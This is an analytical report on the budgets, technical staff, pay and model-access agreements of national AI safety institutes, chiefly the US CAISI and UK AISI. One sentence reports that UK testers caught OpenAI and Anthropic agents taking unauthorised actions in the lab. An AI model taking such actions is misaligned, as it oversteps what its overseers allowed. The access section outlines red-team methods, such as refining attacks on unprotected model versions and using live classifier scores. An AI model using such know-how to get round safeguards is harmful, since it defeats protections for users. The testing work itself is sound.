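FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. NIST's slides start from a base of $11.0 million, which is odd because Congress's figure of $10 million is a ceiling. The centre may draw a little on the rest of NIST's AI budget, or the base may include costs that Congress's figure leaves out.

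The request for 2027 also comes in two versions. NIST's submission to Congress adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million, while the slides give $28.0 million. The difference probably comes from an adjustment for inflation. The submission adds $16.053 million for the centre's expansion and $0.947 million to NIST's whole AI line for rising costs, which together make exactly $17.0 million. The slides seem to credit the full $17.0 million to the centre. The two documents therefore describe the same request, and the difference between their totals does not show that the centre grew.

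NIST wants to spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and publishing evaluations. Pay and benefits for new staff would take up $5.1 million, a little under a third of the increase. Contracts, equipment and running costs would account for most of the rest. Only $0.8 million would go to grants, so very little of the increase would need to be deducted for them.

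The same request would cut much of NIST's other work, and AI is the only programme due for an increase. Biotechnology would lose 35 per cent of its budget after inflation, and cybersecurity would lose $4.5 million. If the centre relies on colleagues in those fields when it tests models for biological or hacking risks, it will have to spend some of its new money replacing help that it used to get free. The in-kind term in the formula could therefore fall as the cash term rises.

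The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 is less than the president requested, even though the bill is meant to strengthen the centre. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He told colleagues that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure, and FedScoop reports that the senior Democrat would have voted for the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that the centre could use more resources, mainly because the people it needs can easily earn more elsewhere.

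The $100 million is best read as an informed guess at the cost of a larger job, since Obernolte tied it to the additional work that Congress expects the centre to take on. It is not evidence that testing at the present scale costs ten times what the centre gets.

### Eight to one, or 1.4 to one

In November 2026 the Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million for the UK (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The official plans support this, since the planned £60 million is $80.3 million at the rate Collins gives, $1 to £0.7472.

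Holding the British figure at $80 million and changing only the American one gives a wide range of ratios.

| American figure | Amount | Stage | UK-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | appropriated, as a ceiling | 8.0 |
| Centre, NIST's base | $11.0 million | starting point for the 2027 request | 7.3 |
| H.R. 9363, each year from 2027 | $20 million | in a bill, not yet law | 4.0 |
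| Centre, fiscal 2027 | $28.0 million | requested | 2.9 |
| All of NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | $56.0 million | appropriated | 1.4 |
| Obernolte's estimate of the need | $100 million | none | 0.8 |

The ratio of 8 is the fairest description of the two bodies in 2026 because it compares one institute with another over partly overlapping periods, and neither budget is only a request. The ratio of 2.9 may become the right one if Congress grants the request in full, but the British figure would then need updating too. At an average of £90 million a year, the UK institute would have about $120 million, 4.3 times the American request and 12 times the 2026 appropriation.

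The ratio of 1.4 compares budgets of different scope. NIST's $56.0 million pays for the centre and for the agency's other AI guidelines, benchmarks and measurement research, with only about a fifth going to the centre. Britain's £60 million pays for the institute alone. It excludes the defence laboratories, the AI Standards Hub and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends part of its budget (a planned £220 million for 2026/27) on AI safety. A fair comparison with the full $56.0 million would need a British total that also includes comparable work at these other bodies.

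A better argument that the ratio of 8 exaggerates the gap between the two governments is that the American figures in the table exclude the National Security Agency's classified work on models' hacking abilities. If that programme is large, the United States could be spending more on testing than Britain does. Outsiders can't tell from public accounts whether it is, so the ratio should be used only to compare the two named institutes.

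Findings also don't increase in proportion to budgets. With about an eighth of the British budget, the US centre ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 and shared the work on Kimi K3. NIST forecasts that the 2027 increase, which would multiply the centre's budget by about two and a half, would double the number of rapid testing reports it publishes that year from four to eight. NIST therefore doesn't seem to expect output to rise in proportion to funding, though its forecast treats all reports as equal and so may miss an improvement in depth.

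Both institutes are small compared with the companies whose models they test. Collins notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year, about 150 times the UK institute's planned budget and about 1,200 times the American centre's. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a better-funded tester because it would benefit the public, or because it would rather deal with one competent federal body than with many others.

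### The other institutes

For most other countries the figures are older, and few of them describe a year's spending on testing.

| Institute | Sum | What it covers | Rough yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | five years, including outside research | US$7 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | set-up of the office, most of which does not test models | none |
| Singapore | S$50 million | a research centre, from 2022 | none |
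| Australia | A$29.9 million | a total for the new institute | depends on the period |

All four budgets are announced sums. Canada's is the easiest to use, but even US$7 million a year overstates what the government's own testers have, because some of it funds academics' own projects through CIFAR. If half went to those projects, the government could redirect about US$3.5 million a year to testing a new model. The true share may be higher or lower.

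The EU's €46.5 million is a poor measure of testing in 2026, because the office's running costs are part of the European Commission's general budget. An analyst could get a useful figure by adding the safety unit's salaries to the yearly value of contracts with outside testers.

Singapore's S$50 million dates from before the Digital Trust Centre became the safety institute, and it paid for broader research. It does not include the testing done at the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

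Australia's A$29.9 million comes from its National AI Plan of December 2025. Australia's institute, like Britain's, is an office inside a ministry, so the sum should be a fairly good measure of spending on the institute's own work once an analyst has established how many years it covers.

The table omits Japan, South Korea, France and India because their institutes draw on the budgets of host organizations, member bodies or partner universities. Any total for these countries would require guessing what share of those budgets goes to testing.

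### Where the 2024 figures came from

Some of the most quoted budget figures come from one brief, published in 2024 by the European think tank CFG, then known as ICFG. The October 2024 table by Araujo and colleagues and a similar one from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, both rely largely on that brief, so agreement between them does not independently confirm the figures.

This matters most for the British entry, "£100 million until 2030". Spread over the seven financial years from 2023/24 to 2029/30, that would be about £14 million ($19 million) a year, nearly twice what the American centre gets. DSIT's plans show £66 million for 2025/26 alone and £306 million for the five years to March 2030, before the extra £120 million. The entry seems to combine two separate facts, and so presents initial funding as a total. The taskforce started with £100 million, and when the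 government created the institute, it also committed to continue the 2024/25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade.

The American entry has stayed more accurate because the centre's funding happened to remain at the $10 million listed for 2024/2025. Singapore's entry of $37 million is the S$50 million from 2022 converted to US dollars, so a reader who converts at a newer exchange rate will get a slightly different number and may mistake the difference for a change in funding.

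Small errors enter newer figures in the same way. In an April 2026 letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (ARI, 2026) put funding for NIST's AI work at $55 million, citing a news article from early January. NIST's table lists $56.0 million. The amount may have changed between the article and the final law, or somebody may have rounded it.

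## Technical staff

Staff numbers track capacity more closely than budgets do, because people choose the tasks, draw out a model's full ability and examine what it did. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. The US centre probably has about 15, but this is an estimate because neither NIST's budget nor the centre's careers page lists a headcount.

### Ways of counting people

A government can authorise a post without filling it. Headcount is the number of people in filled posts, so a half-time worker counts as one. Full-time equivalents (FTE) measure working time, so a full-time employee who joins halfway through the year adds one to the headcount but only 0.5 to that year's FTE.

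NIST's 2027 budget submission shows how much these counts can differ. The agency's AI programme has 93 positions in fiscal 2026 but only 82 FTE. For 2027, NIST has asked for 34 more positions and expects 25 FTE from them, after deducting a 25 per cent "lapse" for the part of the year before new recruits start. An official could therefore truthfully announce 34 new jobs that, if Congress funds them, would add the work of only 25 people in the first year. The existing 93 positions should yield 86 FTE in 2027, up from 82, because people who joined partway through 2026 will work a full year.

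A count of employees leaves out people who do an institute's work without being on its payroll. Secondees are on loan from another employer, and contractors sell the institute a service for a fixed period. The US centre also brings in guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. All of them add to an institute's capacity while it directs their work.

A staff count should exclude outside researchers funded by grants, for the same reason that a budget figure should exclude the grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has funded more than 60 teams, according to the institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. If each team had three members, counting them would nearly double the institute's staff total.

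### Who counts as technical

No standard classification exists specifically for AI testers, but the OECD's Frascati Manual, which governments use for research statistics, divides research personnel into three groups. Researchers are professionals who create new knowledge or develop concepts, models, software and methods. Technicians do skilled technical work, normally under researchers' supervision. Other supporting staff include the clerks and administrators who serve a research project directly.

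The manual also separates a unit's own employees from outside contributors who are fully part of its research, such as some contractors. It calculates FTE by dividing the hours a person spends on research in a year by the hours in a normal working year.

NIST's request for 34 posts shows how the count of technical staff depends on the definition. Five posts are for a programme manager, an analyst and three support staff, which leaves 29 that are technical in the everyday sense. Three of those are IT specialists, who probably belong with the technicians, and an "AI standards architect" could be counted as either a researcher or a technician. The request can therefore fairly be described as 25 or 26 researchers, 29 technical staff or 34 staff. The UK institute gives no definition alongside its figure of over 100 "technical staff", so readers can't tell whether it includes, say, technical programme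 managers.

The Frascati definitions need one change to suit AI safety institutes. The manual excludes routine testing from research, even when researchers do it. Writing a new hacking benchmark is clearly research, but running an existing one on the latest model might not be, and running such tests is a large part of what an institute is for. A sensible adaptation would keep the manual's job categories and its method for calculating FTE, but count hours spent on any testing of advanced models.

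### Current figures

The British team has grown quickly. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By October 2024 the institute had "dozens of researchers", according to Araujo and colleagues. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), gives a figure of over 100 technical staff for July 2026, and the June advert for a director gave a total of about 200 people, including policy, operations and national security staff. The institute's website also uses "over 100", but this is a minimum and would not show recent growth from, for example, 101 to 140.

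The 93 positions in the official table cover all of NIST's AI work, not just the American centre. The centre accounts for $11 million of the programme's $56.9 million base for 2027, but NIST does not give a similar breakdown of staff. If the centre's share of the staff matches its share of the money, it has about 17 of the programme's 86 FTE (86 × 11/56.9). The requested increase offers a rough check because all of it would go to the centre. NIST expects 25 FTE from $16.1 million, and at that rate $11 million would also support about 17.

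The two estimates may agree only because NIST uses similar ratios for both budgets. An upper limit is easier to defend. Each new FTE would cost about $203,000 in pay and benefits, so the centre could employ at most 54 people at that rate, even if it spent its whole base budget on staff. Counting the programme's 82 FTE as the centre's staff would overstate the centre's size about fivefold on the central estimate, and by half at the upper limit. If Congress grants the full request, the centre would grow from about 17 FTE to about 42.

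| Body | Figure | Kind of count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | 14 | researchers | 2023 | Parallel Parliament |
| UK institute | over 100 | technical staff | July 2026 | DSIT |
| UK institute | about 200 | all staff | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| US institute | around 12 | all staff | October 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| US centre | about 17 | all staff, in FTE (estimate) | 2027 base | calculated from NIST |
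| All of NIST's AI work | 93 | positions | fiscal 2026 | NIST |

If 29 in every 34 of the American centre's staff are technical, as in the new request, it has about 15 technical FTE, and Britain's 100 technical staff outnumber them by roughly seven to one. For all staff the ratio is about twelve to one. These ratios mix British headcount with American FTE, which probably exaggerates the gap a little, and they leave out guest researchers and the NSA's classified testers. Even at the upper limit of 54 for the American centre, the British institute would have about twice as many technical staff. Comparing Britain's 100 technical staff with NIST's 93 positions would wrongly suggest that the two countries are about equal.

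The table leaves out Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, the EU AI Office and Australia. Their absence does not mean that they publish no figure or employ few testers. Only Australia's own staff total would compare directly with Britain's, and the other five would need the functional count.

### Why equal headcounts can hide unequal ability

Testing for biological risk requires telling a dangerous answer from one that is plausible but wrong, which a good software engineer usually can't do. A staff total is therefore not very informative until it is split by field. The US centre has six teams, which NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes as small: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. With 17 FTE, the teams average fewer than three people each. One resignation could remove a third of the centre's expertise in biological and chemical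 risks while reducing its total staff by only 6 per cent.

Job titles give only a little information about technical staff's expertise. The 34 posts NIST requested include two senior specialists in offensive hacking. None of the titles mentions biology or chemistry, although NIST wants the funding partly for testing biological and chemical threats. The two "physical scientists" may be chemists, and some of the five evaluation scientists may be biologists.

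Security clearances also limit what staff can do. Judging whether a model's advice would bring someone closer to a working weapon can require comparing it with classified information, which testers without clearance can't see. The US centre employs only American citizens, which probably makes clearances easier to get but excludes foreign researchers, including those who already work for American AI companies.

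Seniority is hard to compare because governments use high grades to offer higher salaries. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at the UK institute between April and October 2025, all in the pay band normally used for directors. They include the heads of testing and alignment, but also four people with the title of research engineer or software engineer. The band can refer to salary alone, so these engineers may be paid like directors without holding that role. An analyst who used grades to measure experience could therefore overestimate how senior the team is.

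All 15 appointments were temporary and approved for 24 months. Unless the institute extends or replaces these appointments, most of the staff will leave during 2027. Short terms reduce capacity even when every post stays full, because new staff need time to learn the institute's tools and tests. If people stay T years on average and contribute little for the first r years, the productive share of the team is 1 − r/T. With six months of learning, the share is 75 per cent for two-year stays and 90 per cent for five-year stays. Two institutes with 40 testers each, one with two-year stays and one with five-year stays, would then have the equivalent of 30 and 36 productive testers.

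The formula leaves out a benefit of turnover. Someone who left a leading developer last month knows how people there get the most out of a model, and that knowledge quickly becomes outdated. Some turnover is therefore good for an institute, provided that the people who maintain its test suites don't all leave at once.

There are signs of harmful turnover in the United States, but no turnover rate is available. According to slides by NIST's Christopher Szakal, NIST as a whole had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. Such cuts are a particular danger for a new body, where many people are recent recruits. The centre itself "has experienced departures", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The plan that Reuters reported in October, to move three senior officials to the White House, would affect about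 a sixth of a 17-person centre. They might keep doing the same work there, in which case a functional count should still include them.

### Pay and recruitment

NIST's request lists technical posts at $143,913 or $169,279 a year, depending on grade. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised its director's job at £100,000 to £162,500 (about $134,000 to $217,000 at the exchange rate used for the budgets). The top of the British range is well above the higher American salary, but the director helps run an organisation of 200 people.

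Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more resources to compete with company pay. FedScoop reports that he also wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a period of public service before they go back to other work. This approach accepts the pay gap. A researcher who would never take a government salary for a whole career might take one for two years. The drawback is the constant retraining described above.

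Members of Congress from both parties have proposed changes to the hiring and pay rules. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) announced the AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill to modernise hiring, arguing that companies "can hire faster and pay more". A draft bill from June 2026, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, would let the US centre pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal scale allows. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticises pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. It proposes a part-time reserve of technologists, which would make it even more important to count staff in FTE, because a hundred reservists might do the work of ten full-time staff.

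Britain has already changed how its institute hires. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute told the Commission in 2024 that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. Civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. In a pilot, the Commission let the institute fill certain kinds of roles without a separate approval for each person, as long as candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews and the institute reported on its use of the scheme. The pilot went well enough for the Commission to expand it and extend the approach to other organisations.

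Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among the institute's successes because it drew strong technical people despite lower pay than companies offer. The British experience suggests that slow hiring and rigid grades are at least as large an obstacle as the pay gap. It is unclear whether the best candidates took the jobs, because nobody publishes how many turned them down.

Low pay is also only a partial explanation for the American centre's small size. None of its six teams was hiring when NIST last updated the careers page, on 30 September 2026, and a centre with no vacancies can't grow, whatever the salary. The AI Security Institute had eight listings in October, but at least four were invitations to express interest, which don't prove that it had money for a post.

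IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the shortage of experts makes briefings to American policymakers rare and vague. It says nobody has the resources to answer questions such as whether AI systems on classified government networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

### Staff who move between institutes and companies

The institutes recruit many of their testers from the companies whose models they test. The UK institute advertises that its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, previously ran OpenAI's governance team, according to the institute. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that this closeness to industry had been productive, but that some analysts worried it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

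Staff who used to work for a developer may own shares in it or find it hard to think badly of old colleagues. Future employment may be the larger problem. Someone on a 24-month contract has to start looking for the next job well before the end, and the likeliest employers include the companies whose models the institute tests. They might then worry that harsh findings would hurt their chances of being hired, even if nobody at the company ever mentions the findings. People who leave also take knowledge of private tests with them, which could help a developer train a model to score well.

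The argument for hiring from developers is that institutes can't get this expertise elsewhere. The science ministry told the Civil Service Commission that the skills "could not be found across government". An institute that refused to hire from developers would have to rely on universities, non-profits and its own training. It could get good people that way, but few of them would have worked on the largest models. The institute would be more independent but probably worse at elicitation, so it might miss dangerous abilities, which would serve the public no better than playing them down.

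That is a strong argument for hiring from companies, but a weak one against restrictions on the people hired. Institutes can make staff sell their shares, temporarily keep them away from a former employer's models, and delay a move to a developer they have recently tested. These restrictions make recruitment harder, but the divestment rules that the America First Policy Institute criticises are one of the main protections against conflicts of interest. Those rules most affect people who hold much of their wealth in a developer's shares, who are often the people an institute most wants to hire.

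Barring staff from working on a former employer's models can also reduce a small institute's capacity. If two of its three biology specialists came from the same company, only one could work on that company's next model, although a headcount would still include all three.

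## Model access agreements

An institute can test a closed model only as far as the developer allows, however good its staff are. The US centre has announced agreements with five developers. The UK institute has had some of the deepest access any developer has publicly described, but in September 2026 it lost part of that access within weeks, with no reported change in its staff, budget or list of partners. The number of agreements an institute has is therefore a poor guide to what it can test.

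### What an agreement settles

Most access agreements are memoranda of understanding, which set out what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the first American ones as not legally binding. A developer can stop sharing models under such a memorandum without breaching a contract.

An agreement has to define which models it covers. The phrase "major new models", for example, leaves it unclear whether version 5.1 counts when the institute has already tested version 5. The agreement also has to specify when access starts and how long it lasts. Even automated tests can take a week or two, so a tester who gets a model three days before launch will probably still be checking the first results when the public gets it. Access after release matters too, because developers keep changing a model's safeguards.

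The parties then decide how much of the model the testers can use, which safeguards the developer will switch off, and who sees the results. The developer nearly always sees them, since it has to fix any problems found, and other agencies and allied governments may see them too. An institute that needs the developer's consent to publish can still warn its own ministers, but outsiders cannot check its work unless the developer agrees.

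Outsiders seldom see the terms of model access agreements. Public notices usually state an agreement's purpose but omit its deadlines, the depth of access it guarantees and the conditions for ending it. Much of the available detail comes from accounts that companies and institutes wrote afterwards, and both have an interest in describing the relationship as a success.

### A scale of depth

Depth of access can be put on a rough scale of five levels.

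| Level | What the tester gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public interface | the model as customers use it | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? |
| 2. Reduced safeguards | a version that does not refuse, or has its filters off | How capable is the underlying model? |
| 3. Internal information | hidden reasoning, scores from safety filters, design documents | Where do the safeguards fail, and why? |
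| 4. Further training | the ability to train the model on new data | How much more dangerous could a skilled misuser make it? |
| 5. Weights | the model itself, on the tester's own computers | What happens inside the model, and do results hold up without the developer's help? |

The best public evidence about levels 2 and 3 comes from two company accounts of work with the British and American institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers a range of versions, from a completely unprotected model to one with full safeguards. Testers could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. The unprotected versions also let them measure the model's abilities and score its harmful answers precisely. At level 3, Anthropic gave them live scores from its classifiers, programs that spot dangerous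 requests, so they could see whether a change in wording had brought an attack closer to success.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists the access given to the UK institute. Its testers received unreleased safeguard prototypes, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

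Testers with that kind of access find more weaknesses, but to learn how likely a real attacker is to find them, they also have to examine the product as the public gets it. OpenAI says the later attacks on its full system required so many flagged attempts that an ordinary user would probably have lost the account first. Level 1 access is also more useful than its place on the scale suggests. The US centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but it was by later attacking the released version that its team found two previously unknown weaknesses that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using.

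The levels are not strictly cumulative. CAISI had the weights when it tested DeepSeek V4, which is level 5 access, but published weights do not include a company's internal documents or the filters it runs on its own service. A good record therefore lists every element of access, not just the highest level. It should also record depth of access separately from timing, because "pre-deployment access" can mean anything from using the model as a customer would, one day before release, to working for months on a version without safeguards.

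Developers have a reason to stop short of level 5. Anyone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without any safeguards, so each government that holds a copy gives thieves another target. An institute can run most tests of dangerous capabilities without the weights if it has enough access to a version with reduced safeguards.

### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after public release. The parties also planned joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce risks. The institute, working closely with its British counterpart, intended to give the companies feedback on safety improvements.

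On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

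It is unclear what the renegotiation changed. The 2024 notice focuses on safety risks and how to reduce them, while the 2026 notice focuses on national security and the state of international competition in AI and does not mention the UK institute. These differences do not prove that the tests changed much, since hacking and biological weapons count both as safety risks and as threats to national security.

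The 2026 notice gives more detail about depth of access. Developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, which puts much of its work at level 2 or above, but "frequently" does not guarantee that the centre will get such a version of the next model.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so cleared staff can use secret information that they could not safely type into a company's ordinary service. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. For a centre with perhaps 15 technical staff, access to specialists it does not employ could matter more than another agreement.

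Wider participation also means more officials see the results. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer deciding what to share, or an ally deciding whether to rely on a result, would want to know who receives the findings.

The June 2026 executive order opened a second route to access, a voluntary preview of up to 30 days. The White House attached requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and calls the change a minor win for the industry. The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, so the general public may get it considerably later.

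This route is narrower than the centre's agreements. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments. It also applies only to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the eligible models the government received.

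A third document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, complicates the count further. Six companies signed this set of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The list omits Microsoft, which has an agreement with the centre, and includes Meta and Nvidia, which are not among the five companies in the centre's announcements. The United States therefore has arrangements with five, six or seven companies, depending on whether an analyst counts the centre's agreements, the accord or both. Only five companies have announced that they will let the centre test their models.

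### The British arrangements

The UK AI Security Institute's access is also voluntary. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing the "in-depth model access" the institute needed for its work, including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

The UK team began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They met with OpenAI about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings. Anthropic describes daily communication at critical times. Agreements rarely promise this sort of help, but testers may save days if they can ask an engineer why a filter behaved oddly.

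A comparison should list research partnerships in a separate column from testing access. The UK's AISI advertises a "new research MOU" with Google DeepMind and, on the same site, "priority access to top models", without defining priority. A research MOU can cover joint papers or shared experiments on models that have been public for a year. Testing access means that the institute gets a new model in time to evaluate it. An MOU belongs under research unless outsiders can confirm that it gives the institute some right to access the developer's next model. AISI may well test Google DeepMind's models before release under another arrangement, but the research MOU alone isn't evidence that it does.

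Voluntary access can end quickly. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model. The British government replied that only days earlier its institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

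Three weeks later, the cause looked less like one company's choice. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September.

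By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies were again free to share, though not required to.

Anthropic has given no public reason for withholding the model, but the American government's policy is a more likely explanation than retaliation for the institute's criticism. The institute's testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab in August, a few weeks before Anthropic withheld the model. But the institute had criticised both companies, and OpenAI still shared GPT-6 Astra.

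### Other countries

Little public information is available about the remaining institutes' agreements. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025 and, in 2026, a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government that covers work with the new Australian institute. Japan and Australia therefore each have at least one agreement with a frontier developer, but these agreements are better classed as cooperation on evaluation and research until there is evidence that either institute has received an unreleased model and been free to test it for dangerous abilities.

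Canada, South Korea, Singapore, France and India have not announced any pre-release testing agreements comparable to the American or British ones. A table should list "none known" for these five rather than "none", because a developer can share a model informally or for a single exercise. Canada and France could presumably get access to models from their domestic developers, Cohere and Mistral respectively, more easily than to OpenAI's.

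An institute with no access agreements can still study open models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute in Seoul or Ottawa could study those abilities at level 5 today if it had the staff and computers. But it would have no warning about the next closed model and no view of the safeguards on the closed models its citizens use.

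### Voluntary and compulsory access

The EU AI Office can demand access to models by law, so its access doesn't depend on a voluntary memorandum that a developer could withdraw from.

However, this power is likely to give the office access to a model later than a good voluntary agreement would. The AI Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, and the office will usually have grounds to evaluate a model only after its release. A model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations, may not be covered by the law until the company offers it in Europe.

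Compulsory access may also be more limited than voluntary access. The Act allows access by various technical means but does not mention a version of the model without safeguards. The office could argue that providing such a version is an appropriate technical means, but the developer could answer that it never placed that version on the market. Even if the office won, its legal right to the model might not include the weekly meetings and special configurations that made the British testing productive. A company under investigation also has good reason to have its lawyers review each answer before sending it.

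The Next Web reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks and still had no access to version 5.1. ENISA's wait shows that a market of hundreds of millions of people doesn't guarantee early access. It doesn't test the AI Office's new powers, because ENISA is a separate body and was negotiating for access.

Supporters of compulsory testing argue, with good reason, that voluntary access is deep only for developers that want to be tested. A company with poor safeguards, or one in a hurry, has the most to hide and can decline. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting in the United States by comparing AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, all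 of which the country checks before they reach the public. Another worry is that an institute will soften its findings to keep its access. The UK institute has published criticism of two of its main partners, which counts against this, but outsiders cannot know what it chose not to publish.

The argument for voluntary testing in the United States is partly legal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* finds it unclear what authority would let a president force companies to undergo vetting, while existing powers allow a voluntary test period at the US centre. A voluntary scheme can start immediately, but it can also be dropped just as quickly. In May 2026 the White House invited company leaders to watch the president sign an order on voluntary testing, then cancelled the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the reversal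 to a few last-minute calls, even though the order disclaimed any mandatory authority. The president signed a revised version in June.

"Voluntary" access also means something different in the US than in the UK. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users. A company that has been through that will be reluctant to refuse a request from the same government, and the UK institute has no comparable means of pressure.

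A legal right to test models would not fully protect Europe from American pressure either. It is much more effective when a developer is reluctant than when the developer's own government opposes access. If the US government forbade a company to share a model abroad while the EU demanded access, the company would have to break one set of rules or keep the model out of Europe.

The most secure arrangement is probably voluntary access backed by a legal power that testers seldom use. Developers would have a reason to cooperate early, and testers would have recourse if a developer refused. However, companies may tell testers less once a regulator can use what they say. The EU's powers are too new to show how much less.

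### Why a count of agreements misleads

Suppose that developers release ten frontier models in a year, and that two institutes, North and South, have the following access to them.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 5 | 2 |
| Models released by its partners | 9 | 5 |
| Models received before release | 7 | 5 |
| Days before release, each time | 3 | 25 |
| Depth | level 1 | levels 1 to 3 |
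| Publication | only with the developer's consent | its own summary of results |

North has two and a half times as many access agreements as South, but it can't measure the underlying hacking ability of any model before release, because its testers encounter refusals and have only three days. South can do this for five models. Its testers have 25 days, which is usually enough for automated tests and a round of manual elicitation. South also has the right to disclose its findings.

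North has one advantage. If the most dangerous model of the year comes from a developer other than South's two partners, South will learn about it when the public does, whereas North may already have seen how the finished product responds. Which institute has better access depends on the question being asked, so a single score can't adequately compare them.

It is better to record coverage at a stated depth and notice:

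C(d, t) = m(d, t) ÷ M

An institute's score is m(d, t)/M, where M is the number of frontier models that developers released in the period and m(d, t) is the number that the institute received with access at level d at least t days before release. For customer-level access at least three days before release, North scores 7/10 and South 5/10. For access with reduced safeguards at least 14 days before release, North scores 0/10 and South 5/10. This fraction can't include the right to publish, which needs its own column marked "free to publish", "only with consent" or "unknown".

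M has to include models from developers with no agreement. Otherwise an institute could reach full coverage by signing an agreement with one company and ignoring the rest. Deciding which models count as frontier models also requires judgment. Two analysts may disagree about a smaller member of a new family, but they can at least publish their lists.

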